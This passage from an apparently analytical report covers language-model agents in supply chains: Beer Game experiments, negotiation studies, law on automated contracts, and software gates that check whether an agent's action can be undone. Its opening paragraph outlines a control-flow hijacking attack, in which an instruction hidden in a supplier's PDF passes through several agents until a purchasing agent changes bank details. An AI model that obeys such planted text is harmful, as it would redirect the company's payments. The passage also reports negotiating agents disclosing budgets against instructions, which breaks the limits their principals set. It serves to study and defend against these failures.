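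In one attack, called control-flow hijacking, text from outside enters the system, trusted agents pass it on, and an agent with more authority acts on it. For example, the text could be an instruction hidden in a supplier's PDF. One agent summarises the PDF, another turns the summary into a task, and a purchasing agent changes the supplier's bank details. Each handover looks normal to the agent that receives it. Attackers may not need false statements, since in some of the surveyed studies a group was misled by reports that were all true.

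The survey also offers a test that works for ordinary faults, which is to remove the interaction between the agents and see whether the failure remains. Yang and colleagues distinguish four roles that interaction can play, but the plant examples here are not theirs.

- *Inherited:* The failure remains much the same without the interaction. A purchasing agent that misreads a quantity would also misread it when working alone.
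- *Amplified:* The failure could happen to a single agent, but interaction makes it likelier or worse. A wrong stock level in a shared record misleads five agents instead of one.
- *Composition-induced:* The failure appears only when agents or steps are combined, as at plant B.
- *Structurally multi-agent:* The failure consists in a relation between agents. Two bidding agents that collude to raise the price of a job are an example.

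Accident rates are a poor guide to a company's risk of attack. Two agents may only rarely claim the same spare castings by accident, but an attacker who knows the production schedule can time the conflict for the week when it does the most harm. The experiments below contain no attackers, so their results apply only to accidents.

### The Beer Game

In a supply chain, a small change in orders can grow as it passes from one company to the next. The standard demonstration is the Beer Game, a classroom simulation from the 1960s. Four players run a retailer, a wholesaler, a distributor and a factory. Each week, every player decides how many cases of beer to order from the next player *upstream* (towards the factory). Players pay for beer in stock and pay more for orders they can't fill. They can't talk to one another, only the retailer sees what customers buy, and deliveries take weeks.

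Under these rules, a player benefits from being cautious, but the group does worse when every player is. When customers buy more, the retailer orders extra to rebuild its reserve. The wholesaler can't tell this extra from real demand, so it adds a reserve of its own, and the distributor and the factory do the same. Orders therefore swing more widely the further upstream they go, which is called the *bullwhip effect*. In *LLMs for Supply Chain Management*, Wang, Hong and colleagues (2025) gave the four roles to language-model agents with different attitudes to risk. Agents that ordered extra to avoid shortages produced the strongest bullwhip effect, and risk-neutral agents produced the weakest.

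In *Reliability and Effectiveness of Autonomous AI Agents in Supply Chain Management*, Long, Simchi-Levi and colleagues (2026) tested how consistent language-model agents are by having them play the same 25-week game 30 times. In the standard version, customers buy 4 cases of beer a week for four weeks and 8 a week from then on. Holding a case in stock costs 0.50 a week, and an unfilled order costs 1.00 per case. An order reaches the supplier after one week, and the beer arrives two weeks after the supplier ships it. Orders cannot be cancelled, so an agent that has ordered too much can only order less later.

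### The agent bullwhip ratio

The ordinary bullwhip effect concerns how one company's orders vary from week to week. Long and colleagues compare the orders that the same company places in the same week of different runs. Demand, instructions and rules are identical in every run, so any difference comes from the agents. *Agent bullwhip* is the growth of this run-to-run variation along the supply chain and over time.

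For a given week, the ratio between neighbouring tiers (stages of the supply chain) is

*Ψ = variance of a tier's orders across runs ÷ variance of the orders of the tier just downstream.*

A ratio above 1 means that variation grows on the way upstream. The following orders for one week in four runs are invented.

| Tier | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 | Run 4 | Variance | Ratio Ψ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
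| Retailer | 7 | 8 | 8 | 9 | 0.5 | – |
| Wholesaler | 6 | 8 | 8 | 10 | 2 | 4 |
| Distributor | 2 | 8 | 8 | 14 | 18 | 9 |

All three tiers order 8 cases on average, so a manager who looked only at averages would see no difference between them. But the variance of the distributor's orders is 4 × 9 = 36 times that of the retailer's. A second ratio is the variance of one tier's orders in a given week divided by the variance of its orders the week before. If the wholesaler's variance rose from 2 to 3, this ratio would be 1.5.

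In the runs with Qwen-3 4B, a small language model from the Chinese company Alibaba, orders varied more further up the supply chain and later in the game. In week 15, the retailer's orders hardly differed between runs, the wholesaler's differed more, and the distributor's and factory's differed most. The distributor's orders also became less consistent as the game went on, although the agents received feedback on their costs. Early differences in orders led to different stocks and backlogs, which caused further differences in orders.

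### Average costs and worst runs

The table shows the costs of 30 runs with three models, without special training or safeguards. The coefficient of variation is the standard deviation divided by the mean.

| Model | Mean cost | Coefficient of variation | Worst run |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 3,927 | 45% | 8,644 |
| Llama 4 Maverick 17B | 4,026 | 52% | 8,912 |
| Qwen-3 4B | 1,585 | 26% | 2,847 |

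With GPT-5 mini and Llama 4 Maverick, the worst run cost more than twice the average. A company can't attempt the same quarter 30 times, so when its decisions are irreversible, the worst run matters at least as much as the average. Phi-4 and DeepSeek-R1-0528 had a more basic problem: they broke simple ordering rules in over a quarter of cases.

Long and colleagues claim that in a 20-week version of the game, their best agents cut costs by up to 80% compared with teams of Georgia Tech students. This figure compares averages, which a few teams with very high costs can dominate. For the 25-week game, the paper lists seven student teams and leaves out one that spent almost 80,000. The remaining six average about 6,240 (the paper gives 6,739), and two of them account for 71% of the total. Four of the six spent less than the average for GPT-5 mini. The best team spent 1,582.50, almost exactly the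 average for Qwen. So Qwen played about as well as a very good student team, while the other two models did worse than most teams, though better than the worst ones.

### Demand or decisions?

Orders vary for two reasons. Customers buy different amounts, and an agent may respond differently to the same purchases. Long and colleagues separate the two with a standard formula from statistics:

*order variance = variance of the average order for each demand pattern + average variance of orders within each demand pattern.*

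The first term is the demand-driven part and the second is the decision-driven part. Suppose demand is equally likely to be low or high. When it is low, an agent orders 6 cases in half of the runs and 10 in the other half, so its orders average 8 with a variance of 4. When it is high, the agent orders 14 or 22 equally often, so its orders average 18 with a variance of 16. The demand-driven part is the variance of the two averages, which is 25. The decision-driven part is the average of the two variances, which is 10. The total variance is 35, of which 10 would remain even if the company could forecast demand perfectly.

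Long and colleagues isolated this second part by fixing customer demand at 4 cases every week. The orders still differed between runs, and the differences still grew upstream and over time. So smoother demand or better forecasts can't remove the problem.

They also calculate how such variation spreads when each tier follows a simple ordering rule. A tier updates its forecast each week by giving the latest order it received a weight of λ and its old forecast the remaining weight. It then orders enough to bring its stock, including beer on the way and minus its backlog, up to θ times the forecast, plus a random error with variance σ². If all tiers have the same θ, λ and σ², the decision-driven variance at the *k*-th tier is at least

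2σ²(1 + Γ + Γ² + … + Γ<sup>*k*−1</sup>), where Γ = 1 + 2θλ + 2θ²λ² ÷ (2 − λ).

A common choice for a two-week lead time is θ = 3, which gives Γ = 2.6 when λ = 0.2. If σ² is 1, the minimum rises from 2 at the retailer to about 56 at the factory. The model allows negative orders and assumes that the tiers make independent errors, which is doubtful when all four agents run on the same language model. Long and colleagues use this rule to show how delays and local decisions can turn small errors into large ones, without claiming that language models follow it.

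### Majority voting

A common way to make a language model more reliable is to ask it the same question several times and take the most frequent answer. Long and colleagues tried this with 10 and then 100 samples for every order. The orders still differed widely between runs, and extreme orders still occurred. Taking the median instead gave similar results.

This is surprising, since the median of 100 answers should normally vary much less than a single answer. The formula above may partly explain it. If voting halved σ², the minimum variance at the factory would fall from 56 to 28, but it would still be 28 times the variance at the retailer. Long and colleagues also point to the agents' consistent tendency to overreact to backlogs and forget beer already on its way. Voting can't correct an error that most of the samples share, so a plant that asks several copies of one model to approve an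 order could get the same wrong answer from most of them.

### A budget cap

A much cruder measure worked better. Long and colleagues gave each agent a budget, and the agent could not place orders beyond it. This stopped the panic buying that followed a shortage. In the 20-week game, the cap cut average costs by 25% for GPT-5 mini, 39% for the older GPT-4o mini and 41% for Llama 4 Maverick. It cut them by only 3% for Qwen, which already did well. (The paper's appendix labels the Qwen model in these runs as Qwen2.5 3B, so it may not be the same model as in the longer game.)

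The cap helped Qwen more over 25 weeks, possibly because early mistakes have more time to grow in a longer game. Qwen's average cost fell by 22% and the cost of its worst run by 45%, while its coefficient of variation fell from 26% to 12%.

In the 25-week experiment, the cap limited spending to twice the total customer demand, which the experimenters knew because they had set it themselves. A company doesn't know next quarter's demand, and as Long and colleagues point out, a loose cap gives little protection, while a tight one may stop an agent from responding to a real rise in sales. The 22% is therefore probably close to the best case for a cap of this kind. Like other fixed limits, the cap also restricts how far an agent can go wrong without improving its decisions.

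### Training together and training apart

Long and colleagues also trained Qwen for the game with reinforcement learning, in which a model makes many attempts and training strengthens the choices that turned out well. Their method, *group relative policy optimisation*, works as follows:

1. The current model plays all four roles in a group of simulated games with randomly drawn demand.
2. For each role and week, the method adds up the costs from that week to the end of the game.
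3. It compares these costs across the group. If the wholesaler's remaining costs in four games are 80, 100, 100 and 120, the average is 100 and the standard deviation is about 14. The order in the cheapest game gets a score of 20 ÷ 14, or about +1.4, and the order in the most expensive game gets −1.4.
4. Training makes orders with positive scores more likely and orders with negative scores less likely. It also keeps the model from moving too far from its original version.

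All four roles train one shared model, and each then runs its own copy using only local information. In 30 games with the standard demand, the average cost fell from 1,585 to 952, the coefficient of variation from 26% to 13%, and the cost of the worst run from 2,847 to 1,353. No order reached 100 cases, even without a budget cap, and adding the cap brought little further improvement.

When Long and colleagues instead trained a separate model for each tier on that tier's own costs, the results were worse than with no training. Orders still varied widely, and extreme orders appeared in the later weeks. Each model had learned to reduce its own costs, but the supply chain formed by the four models was still unstable.

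Long and colleagues conclude that training needs system-level rewards, meaning scores based on the costs of the whole chain, but their own results make this less certain. Of the four scoring methods they tried, the one that worked best, which they used for the main results, scored each role by its own later costs. They also trained each separate model on its own costs, so the single model's advantage may come mainly from pooling the experience of all four roles. Either way, a company that owns every tier could arrange joint training fairly easily. Independent firms would have to share cost data or training results that they normally keep from one another.

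### Newer models and real supply chains

All three models in the cost table date from 2025, and one of them, Qwen-3 4B, has only about four billion parameters (the numbers adjusted in training), far fewer than the leading models. Stronger models have appeared since and may order more consistently, but a separate study gives some reason for caution. In *Dynamics of Cognitive Heterogeneity*, Jiang, Hong and colleagues (2026) ran the Beer Game 32 times for 20 weeks in each of several set-ups. They drew weekly demand at random between 0 and 8 and told the agents about this distribution in advance. Orders varied less overall with GPT-5 than with GPT-4.1, a weaker model at reasoning, with a median variance of about 14 compared with 23. But order variance still grew along the chain by about the same proportion, 74.3% with GPT-5 and 74.2% with GPT-4.1.

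In the same study, a conventional formula that follows recent demand and caps each order produced no statistically significant bullwhip effect. This supports OMP's choice to keep calculations out of the language model.

The two studies found different effects from sharing information. When Jiang and colleagues showed agents the stocks and backlogs of the other tiers, order variance fell for all four models. Long and colleagues found that such data helped little and often worsened the bullwhip effect, although telling every agent the current customer demand cut costs by 7% to 38%. The models and demand patterns differed, so a company would have to test whether more data steadies its own agents.

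Small changes in wording also matter. In the 20-week game, Long and colleagues changed the stated goal from minimising total costs to minimising a weighted average of backlog and holding costs. This cut costs by 44% for GPT-4o mini. They call the effect on more advanced models negligible, but according to the figures in their appendix, costs rose by 22% for GPT-5 mini.

Real supply chains differ from the game in ways that could make agents safer or more dangerous. Buyers and suppliers can telephone each other, and a planner may query an order ten times the usual size. But the game has only one product and a single line of companies, and its beer never spoils or goes out of date. It also leaves out actions such as reselling a delivery slot or cutting metal for a customer who then withdraws. The game's percentages won't apply to a plant, but small differences will probably still grow through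 delays and local decisions, because real supply chains have both.

### More autonomy upstream and downstream

If mistakes grow upstream, it might seem sensible to supervise the agents there most closely. Trumpler, Furlan de Assis and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic AI Autonomy Assessment*, found a pattern that points the other way. They measure autonomy with a score between 0 and 1:

*autonomy score = w*<sub>1</sub> *× share of tasks the agent set itself + w*<sub>2</sub> *× share of tasks it did without consulting anyone,*

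where the two weights add up to 1. With equal weights, an agent that sets itself 6 of its 10 tasks and consults a user about 2 of them scores 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.7.

Trumpler and colleagues ran a ten-week Beer Game 240 times. In each run, they gave one tier one of five instructions, ranging from leaving every decision to the user to working with no user involvement, while the other tiers had a middle setting. A 0.1 increase in the score was associated with costs about €21 lower for the distributor, against an average of €211, and about €7 higher for the retailer, against an average of €157. Costs also tended to fall for the factory and rise for the wholesaler as the score increased, but neither of these trends was statistically significant.

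The two significant results are also weak, with p-values (the probabilities of seeing effects at least this large by chance) of 0.028 and 0.018. A standard correction for testing four tiers would require a p-value below 0.0125. However, a combined analysis of all four tiers also found the difference between upstream and downstream, with a p-value of 0.015. The short game is another weakness. Beer takes at least four weeks to arrive, so orders placed after week 6 can't arrive before the game ends.

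Trumpler and colleagues suggest that autonomy helps upstream because conditions there are more uncertain, and that agents close to the customer benefit from human oversight. Their experiment can't test the benefit of oversight, because the simulated user approved every request and so no consultation ever changed a decision. The differences must come from how the instructions affected the agents' own behaviour. The analysis also compares each tier's autonomy with that tier's own costs, so a distributor's savings could have come from keeping less stock and leaving the wholesaler with the shortage.

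## What happens when agents renegotiate deliveries with other firms?

The players in the Beer Game can't talk to one another, and they can't cancel or reschedule an order. A purchasing agent in a real company can ask a supplier to do either of these things to an order it has placed. Negotiation gives agents a way to correct mistakes, but it also involves a second company with its own interests, whose actions the first company can't reverse.

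### From offer to reliance

In the castings case, the later delivery began as an offer. Suppose the 400 castings cost €50 each, and the supplier's agent offers a 5% discount, worth €1,000, if delivery moves from the start of week 2 to the start of week 5. The change then goes through three stages.

1. *Offer, on the morning of day 1.* Nothing has changed yet. The purchasing agent can decline or ignore the message, and the supplier can usually withdraw it.
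2. *Acceptance, that afternoon.* The new date replaces the old one. Plant B no longer has a right to castings in week 2, and can get the old date back only if the supplier agrees.
3. *Reliance, on day 5.* The supplier sells the free slot to another customer. Even a helpful supplier can't restore the old date now without letting that customer down.

Plant B can therefore reverse the change on its own only until acceptance. From then until reliance, it needs the supplier's goodwill or terms that the two firms agreed earlier. After reliance, the supplier can no longer help. The gap between acceptance and reliance is four days here, but it could shrink to seconds if the supplier's own agent resells free slots automatically.

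### Negotiating agents in use

Liang and Xu (2026), in *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, report that the retailer Walmart has deployed agents from the software company Pactum to negotiate with thousands of suppliers. These agents handle "tail spend", the many small purchases that human buyers have no time to negotiate. Liang and Xu also name Arkestro, Globality and Fairmarkit, whose software manages procurement negotiations for Boeing, BP and other large buyers. The paper cites mainly the vendors' websites and doesn't report how many deals the agents close without a person's approval, or how many of those deals change a delivery date.

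Small purchases are a sensible place to start letting agents negotiate, because a single overpriced contract costs little. However, an agent that repeats the same error in thousands of contracts can cause a large loss. Cheap parts can also be critical, since a missing €2 seal can stop a production line.

In *Agentic AI Liability in Autonomous Supply Chain Decisions*, the American law firm Foley & Lardner claims that Walmart also uses agents that restock and reroute goods on their own, and that agents at the freight company Flexport manage about 40% of its forwarding operations. The article gives no source for either claim and doesn't define "manage".

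### 9,840 simulated negotiations

Better evidence on how the agents bargain comes from simulation. Liang and Xu had nine models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba negotiate a supply contract 9,840 times in all. One agent plays a seller that makes a product for 30 per unit, and the other plays a buyer that can resell it for 60. They bargain over a quantity *q* and a total payment *T*. Only the buyer knows whether its customers' demand is high (80 units on average) or low (40 units). The agents take turns making offers, with a written message alongside each, for up to ten rounds. If they don't agree, both earn nothing. If they do,

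*buyer's profit = 60 × expected sales − T* and

*seller's profit = T − 30q.*

The instructions give both agents the profit formulas and tell them to reject any deal with a negative expected profit.

The buyer's calculation is harder than the seller's, because a buyer can't sell more than its customers want. Suppose a buyer with high demand considers paying 4,700 for 80 units. If it assumes that it will sell all 80, it calculates a revenue of 4,800 and a profit of 100. But demand falls short of 80 about half of the time, so the buyer can expect to sell only about 76 units. Its expected revenue is therefore about 4,560, which gives an expected loss of about 140. In the main experiment, the buyer paid more than its expected revenue in 109 of the 138 loss-making deals.

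In that experiment, each model negotiated against a copy of itself, 2,160 times altogether. The agents agreed in 98.9% of cases. The table shows the results for the three tiers Liang and Xu sorted the models into.

| Tier | Models | Agreement | Average rounds | Share of the possible joint profit | Loss-making deals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagship | GPT-5.2, Gemini-3-Pro, Qwen3-Max | 100.0% | 3.25 | 98.9% | 0.0% |
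| Middle | GPT-5-mini, Gemini-3-Flash, Qwen3-32B | 99.9% | 2.93 | 96.4% | 0.6% |
| Baseline | GPT-4o-mini, Gemini-2.5-Flash, Qwen2.5-14B | 96.8% | 2.75 | 91.0% | 19.2% |

The 19.2% is an average across models that performed very differently. GPT-4o-mini accepted loss-making terms in 36.2% of its deals and Qwen2.5-14B in 20.0%, but Gemini-2.5-Flash did so in only 2.9%. Gemini-2.5-Flash can work through a problem step by step before it answers. The other two can't, but they are also the oldest models in the test, so the experiment can't show whether reasoning or general progress made the difference. A company choosing a model today would probably pick neither of these older models, unless it wanted the cheapest one for thousands of small contracts.

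The 0.0% failure rate comes from 720 negotiations, so the true rate could still be as high as about 0.4%, or 40 bad contracts in 10,000. In a separate test, flagship models from different companies negotiated with each other 1,440 times. Three deals lost money for one side, and Qwen3-Max was the seller in all three.

### Delay and the division of profit

The models took 2.98 rounds on average to agree, whereas perfectly rational agents would need 1.25 according to the game theory that Liang and Xu use as a benchmark. To account for delay, the experiment multiplies each party's profit by a discount factor for every round after the first. If the parties agree in round 3, a profit of 1,000 is worth 810 with a factor of 0.9 and 160 with a factor of 0.4. Delay cost between 21% and 34% of the possible joint profit, depending on the factors.

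Liang and Xu treat these losses as a stress test, because a round between two agents takes only seconds. In a supply chain, however, delay matters when people or deadlines are involved. If a manager takes a day to approve each counter-offer, three rounds take three days, and by then a delivery can move out of the zone in which cancelling is free. Liang and Xu recommend capping the number of rounds and escalating stalled negotiations.

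An agent can also give away most of the profit without making a loss. When OpenAI's models negotiated with themselves, the buyer received 40% of the joint profit on average. With Google's models the buyer received 50%, and with Alibaba's Qwen models 70%. Qwen3-Max left 91% to the buyer when it played both sides, and kept 27% as a seller against the other two companies' flagship models. The discount factors written into the instructions also affected the split, since an agent that appears to be in a hurry gets worse terms. Liang and Xu attribute 90% of the explained variation in the split to these discount factors, but the four variables in their analysis together explain only about 15% of the total variation. A company therefore couldn't predict the terms of a single deal from its agent's settings.

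Liang and Xu deliberately left out the safeguards that companies put around these agents, such as approval rules, databases for checking costs, escalation and human sign-off. They also note that commercial systems such as Pactum's give the agent permitted ranges and fallback rules. The 19.2% therefore measures how often the weaker models make a certain error, and a company with working safeguards should lose money less often. In another respect, the game is easier than renegotiating a delivery, because both parties earn nothing without an agreement and almost any deal is an improvement. A purchasing agent that declines a change still has its original contract, which may be worth more than the new one.

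### Overspending

In *The Automated but Risky Game*, Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025) had nine AI models bargain over the prices of cars, electronics and houses. Each model played both buyer and seller against every other model and itself. For each of 50 products, the buyer received one of five budgets, ranging from 20% above the retail price to 20% below the seller's cost. With the lowest budget, the correct result is no deal.

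Qwen2.5-7B, a small model, exceeded its budget in 11.8% of cases as a buyer and sold below cost in 7.9% as a seller. The figures for GPT-3.5 were 6.3% and 5.8%. Six of the nine models stayed below 3% in both roles. GPT-4o-mini had the lowest rate of overspending, at 0.4%, but made more loss-making deals than any other model in Liang and Xu's experiment. This may be because comparing a price with a budget takes one step, while working out expected sales takes several. Testing whether an agent keeps to a budget therefore doesn't show a company whether the agent can recognise an unprofitable contract.

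Generous budgets also led some buyers to pay more than the retail price. Often, the seller had asked for their budget and they had revealed it, despite being instructed not to unless necessary. Sellers then aimed for that figure. Even without such disclosures, buyers with more money tended to accept the first price that fitted their budget, and average discounts shrank by almost nine percentage points across the range of budgets.

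As with news of a shortage, an agent can't take back a price ceiling once the supplier has read it, even if they never reach a deal. A company can reduce this risk by leaving the ceiling out of the agent's instructions and having a separate system reject offers above it. The agent would waste some time on deals that the system blocks, but this would be less expensive for the company than paying the ceiling every time.

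The products were consumer goods, and the models are now old. GPT-4o estimated the sellers' costs and judged whether the two sides had reached a deal, so some of the recorded violations may be measurement errors.

### Project Deal

The agents in Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) traded real belongings. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, recruited 69 of its employees and gave each a budget of $100. Claude briefly interviewed them about what they wanted to sell and buy, and their answers went into their agents' instructions. For a week, the agents advertised, haggled and closed deals in a workplace chat without asking anyone for approval. Anthropic ran four versions of the market at the same time, and the employees exchanged goods based on only one of them. In that version, the agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total.

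In two of the versions, each employee had an even chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model, instead of Claude Opus 4.5. For the same item, Opus obtained $2.68 more as a seller and paid $2.45 less as a buyer, at a median price of $12. The employees didn't notice the difference, and rated the fairness of Opus's deals at 4.05 on average and Haiku's at 4.06, on a scale from 1 to 7 with 4 as perfectly fair. A company that wants to know whether its agent bargains badly should therefore compare the prices of similar purchases, because the people the agent buys for may be content with a worse deal.

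The participants were volunteers who traded with colleagues and had little to lose, so the fact that the market ran smoothly doesn't show that agents could trade between competing firms. Anthropic also says it doesn't think agents should work without human approval in practice.

One agent bought its owner a snowboard identical to one he already had. It had judged his taste correctly but didn't know what he owned. Similarly, a purchasing agent that doesn't know about a stock transfer can order castings the firm already has.

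### An automatic profit check

Liang and Xu consider an automatic profit check indispensable for models in the baseline tier, and want it to cover both parties' profits. Two separate firms rarely show each other their costs, so in practice each would have to check its own side. For a change to an existing delivery, such a check could work as follows:

1. Software reads the quantity, price and date from fixed fields in the offer instead of from the conversation, and checks the units. In four of Liang and Xu's contracts, GPT-4o-mini had entered a price per unit where the total payment belonged.
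2. It calculates the expected profit under the new terms, using costs and demand from the company's own records.
3. It does the same for the existing contract, which stays in force if the agent declines.
4. It sends the acceptance only if the new terms are better by a set margin. Otherwise it blocks the deal or escalates it.

The third step is easy to leave out. If the existing contract is worth €6,000 to the company and the changed one €2,000, a check that rejects only loss-making contracts would approve a change that costs the company €4,000.

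The check is a gate as this report uses the term, because it runs outside the agent. A language model that miscalculates expected sales can't make the check accept the result. But the check evaluates a deal using only the figures it receives. In one of Foley & Lardner's scenarios, an agent reads duplicated demand data and orders far too much. If the check uses the same data, it will calculate that the order is profitable.

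The check also fails in the castings case, even though all the data are correct. It approves the later delivery because the change earns a discount of €1,000 and the 400 castings in stock let plant B work until week 5. The stock agent's transfer passes a separate check because plant A can use the castings at once. Together, the two decisions stop plant B for three weeks. If each week of standstill costs €10,000, the company loses €30,000 of production to save €1,000. To prevent this, the check would have to test the joint constraint at plant B with the transfer included. Even then, another agent could take the castings a minute after the test, unless the system commits the decisions together.

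### When the agreement binds

A company usually can't escape a bad deal by pointing out that no person approved it. The main US law on this point is the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a model statute that every state except New York has adopted, according to Proskauer's *Contract Law in the Age of Agentic AI*. Under the Michigan Legislature's *Uniform Electronic Transactions Act* (2000), two parties' electronic agents can form a contract even if nobody knew what the agents were doing or reviewed the terms. Ohio's version, reproduced in Trellis' *Section 1306.13 Automated transaction contracts terms*, adds that the law that would otherwise apply determines the contract's terms. A company can therefore still raise other objections, such as fraud or mistake, under ordinary contract law.

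The Act's own rule for mistakes protects only individuals, so a company whose agent orders too much can't use it. Under the rule, someone who types 1,000 instead of 100 into a supplier's ordering system can avoid the order if the system offered no chance to correct the error. The person must also report the mistake promptly, return what arrived and have gained nothing from it.

Another provision is more useful to firms. It applies when two companies have agreed on a procedure for detecting errors in the messages between them, such as repeating each order back to the sender. If one company follows the procedure and the other doesn't, the first can avoid the effect of an error that the second would have caught by following it.

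UNCITRAL, the United Nations commission that works to harmonise trade law, adopted its Model Law on Automated Contracting in 2024. It is a template for national legislation and has no force until a state enacts it. It covers changing and ending contracts as well as forming them (UNCITRAL, 2025). Under Article 7, two firms can agree on how to attribute the actions of automated systems. If they haven't, an action is attributed to whoever uses the system for that purpose, even if the outcome is surprising.

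Article 8, which states may leave out, contains a narrow exception. The other party can't rely on an automated action if two conditions hold:

- The company using the system could not reasonably have expected the action.
- The other party knew, or should have known, that the company did not expect it.

If an agent that has ordered 400 castings a month for years suddenly orders 40,000, the supplier should probably suspect an error. But it's normal for a buyer to accept a discount for a later delivery, and the supplier can't see plant B's stock or the transfer to plant A. The exception therefore wouldn't help the company in the castings case.

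Many sales of goods between firms in different countries fall under the UN sales convention of 1980. Its Article 29 allows the parties to change a contract simply by agreeing. If their written contract requires changes to be in writing, an informal agreement normally has no effect. However, a company can lose this protection if its conduct has led the other side to rely on the change. If a buyer's agent regularly moves deliveries by chat message and the buyer accepts the goods on the new dates, the buyer may find it hard to insist on a signed document later.

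The convention also determines when the legal part of the undo window closes. An acceptance takes effect when it reaches the party that made the offer, and the sender can withdraw it only with a message that arrives no later than the acceptance. This right was of some use when acceptances travelled by post, but it is almost useless between agents that answer within seconds. A reply that accepts the discount but names a different delivery date is normally a counter-offer, so an agent that treats it as a finished deal may release stock that it still needs.

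### Mistakes by algorithms

The 2020 decision of Singapore's Court of Appeal in *Quoine v B2C2* shows that a trade between programs can be binding even when the price is absurd. In 2017, a fault at Quoine's cryptocurrency exchange left its market with almost no offers. B2C2's trading program fell back on a price that its programmer had set for such moments, and sold the cryptocurrency ether for about 250 times the market rate. The buyers were customers whose positions the exchange's software was closing. Quoine cancelled the trades the next day, and a majority of the court held that this broke its contract with B2C2.

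A contract may fail if one party was mistaken about its terms and the other knew this. Programs don't know anything, so the majority asked what B2C2's programmer had known and intended. The programs were deterministic, meaning the same input always produced the same output, and the price resulted from a choice the programmer had made in advance. The court found that he had not made that choice to exploit someone's mistake. One judge dissented, arguing that any reasonable trader would have seen at once that something had gone badly wrong.

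It is unclear how this reasoning applies to a language model. Its output can differ from one run to the next, and nobody writes the rule that leads to a particular offer. A court might look at the knowledge of the model's developer, the vendor who built the agent, or the buyer who wrote its instructions. While drafting the Model Law, UNCITRAL considered a provision on how to establish a party's state of mind when an automated system acts for it. One suggestion was to look at the system's design and the circumstances of its use. UNCITRAL left the provision out, partly because national rules vary widely, so judges will have to decide. Until they do, a company has more certainty if it settles the matter with its suppliers in advance.

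### Writing an undo window into the contract

The European Law Institute, an association of lawyers and legal scholars, is working with the UN's trade law commission (UNCITRAL) on standard terms for automated contracting between businesses. *ELI Model Contractual Terms on Automated Contracting in Business Transactions* (Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell and Twigg-Flesner, 2026) is a working draft that the institute has not yet approved. Two firms could add its clauses to a framework contract, a general agreement that governs their later orders.

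In the draft, a company normally bears the legal effects of what its system does, but it can be released from an "unexpected outcome". The parties choose whether "unexpected" covers any action outside the parameters or purposes stated in the contract, actions that the parties could not reasonably expect, or deviations from the settings that the user chose. Under one version of the release clause, the company must also promptly tell the other side that it doesn't want to be bound. If it does, it is free of the deal even after acceptance, and if it doesn't, the deal stands.

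How well the clause works depends on the limits of authority in the contract. In the castings case, the delivery moves by 21 days. If the contract permits agents to move deliveries by up to 30 days, the change is within the parameters and plant B must accept it. If the limit is 7 days, the change is an unexpected outcome, and the company can withdraw when someone notices the shortage on day 2. A limit that appears only in the agent's instructions offers much less protection, because the supplier cannot know about it.

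The draft also lets the parties restrict which systems they may use. In one version, a company that uses an unapproved system bears all the consequences, compensates the other party for its losses and can't object to unexpected outcomes. If the contract lists approved systems by name and version, a vendor's routine update might unexpectedly expose a company to these terms by making its agent unapproved. The draft allows the parties to specify what a system must be able to do instead of naming it, which would reduce this risk.

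"Promptly" is vague when a supplier's agent can resell a slot in seconds. The terms also bind only the two firms, so a notice can't recover a slot the supplier has already sold to a third company. A fixed *confirmation period* avoids this problem. For example, a delivery change agreed by agents could take effect after 48 hours. Either side could withdraw before then, and the contract would require the supplier to keep the old slot free in the meantime. The period helps only if something checks the decision before it ends. In this case, Plant B's planning run on the night of day 1 would show the shortage, and the company could withdraw the next morning at no cost.

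Keeping a slot free costs the supplier something, so it may offer a smaller discount, say €800 instead of €1,000. The window then costs the company €200 per change. A bad deal like the one at plant B costs it a net €29,000, so the window saves money overall if it prevents more than one such deal in every 145 changes. The company could do without the window for routine changes to deliveries of plentiful parts.

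Cancellation terms can cover the time after confirmation. The contract could let plant B return to the old date for free until the supplier reassigns the slot, and require plant B to pay the supplier's actual costs after that. It should also require the supplier to give notice before reassigning the slot, so that plant B knows when the free period ends.

### Who bears the loss

Without special contract terms, most of the loss falls on the company that used the agent. UNCITRAL's guide starts from the principle that a business using an automated system bears the risk of what the system produces. If an agent orders 600 castings instead of 400, the supplier sees nothing unusual and can deliver, and the company pays €10,000 for castings it doesn't need. The supplier is at risk mainly when it should have recognised an error. If it starts making an order for 40,000 castings without checking with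 the buyer, it may have to bear the cost of those it can't sell. Undo windows also shift some losses to suppliers. A supplier that keeps a slot free for 48 hours may lose another customer, and if the buyer then withdraws, the supplier gets nothing unless the contract provides for payment.

The company could try to recover its loss from the agent's vendor. The Model Law doesn't affect such claims, which depend on the contract and the applicable law. According to Foley & Lardner, standard contracts often limit the vendor's liability to the fees paid, which may be no more than a year's subscription. They also commonly exclude consequential damages, meaning indirect losses such as lost production, express freight or excess stock. If a manufacturer pays €12,000 a year for its agent and a faulty decision stops a plant at a cost of €30,000, the manufacturer could recover at most €12,000. If the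 contract excludes lost production, it could recover nothing.

Foley & Lardner advises manufacturers to negotiate higher liability limits, exceptions to the exclusion of consequential damages, and compensation for third-party claims. It also recommends writing the limits of the agent's authority into the vendor contract and securing access to logs of the agent's decisions. The firm sells advice on such contracts, but its point about logs is hard to dispute, because a wrong decision can come from the model, the data, the configuration or a lack of supervision, and different companies may be responsible for each.

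Logs can also show that nobody delivered a faulty product. In the castings case, the stock agent and the purchasing agent could come from two vendors, and both worked as promised. The supplier also did what it had agreed to do. The company would therefore have no one to claim from and would have to cover the €29,000 itself.

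## Can software tell beforehand which actions cannot be undone?

A profit check compares a new deal with the existing contract, but it doesn't show whether the company could still get out of the deal later. A software gate can check this too, before a tool call runs, and hold the call if it finds no way to undo it. The software works quickly and treats identical calls alike. However, it relies on tool descriptions written in advance, and in tests many of these were doubtful or incomplete.

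### From tool call to decision

Suppose the stock agent tries to send 300 castings from plant B to plant A on this afternoon's truck. A gate between the agent and the ERP system could handle the call in four steps.

1. *Read the call.* The gate reads the tool's name and its arguments, here the part, the quantity, the two plants and the departure time. The name alone isn't enough, since the same tool may also move stock between two shelves.
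2. *Find the declared means of recovery.* The gate looks up the record for this kind of call. According to the record, cancelling the transfer reverses it, provided the truck hasn't left.
3. *Check the current state.* The ERP system shows that the castings are still at plant B and that the agent has permission to cancel transfers.
4. *Decide.* The gate allows the call, blocks it or escalates it to a person, depending on the company's policy.

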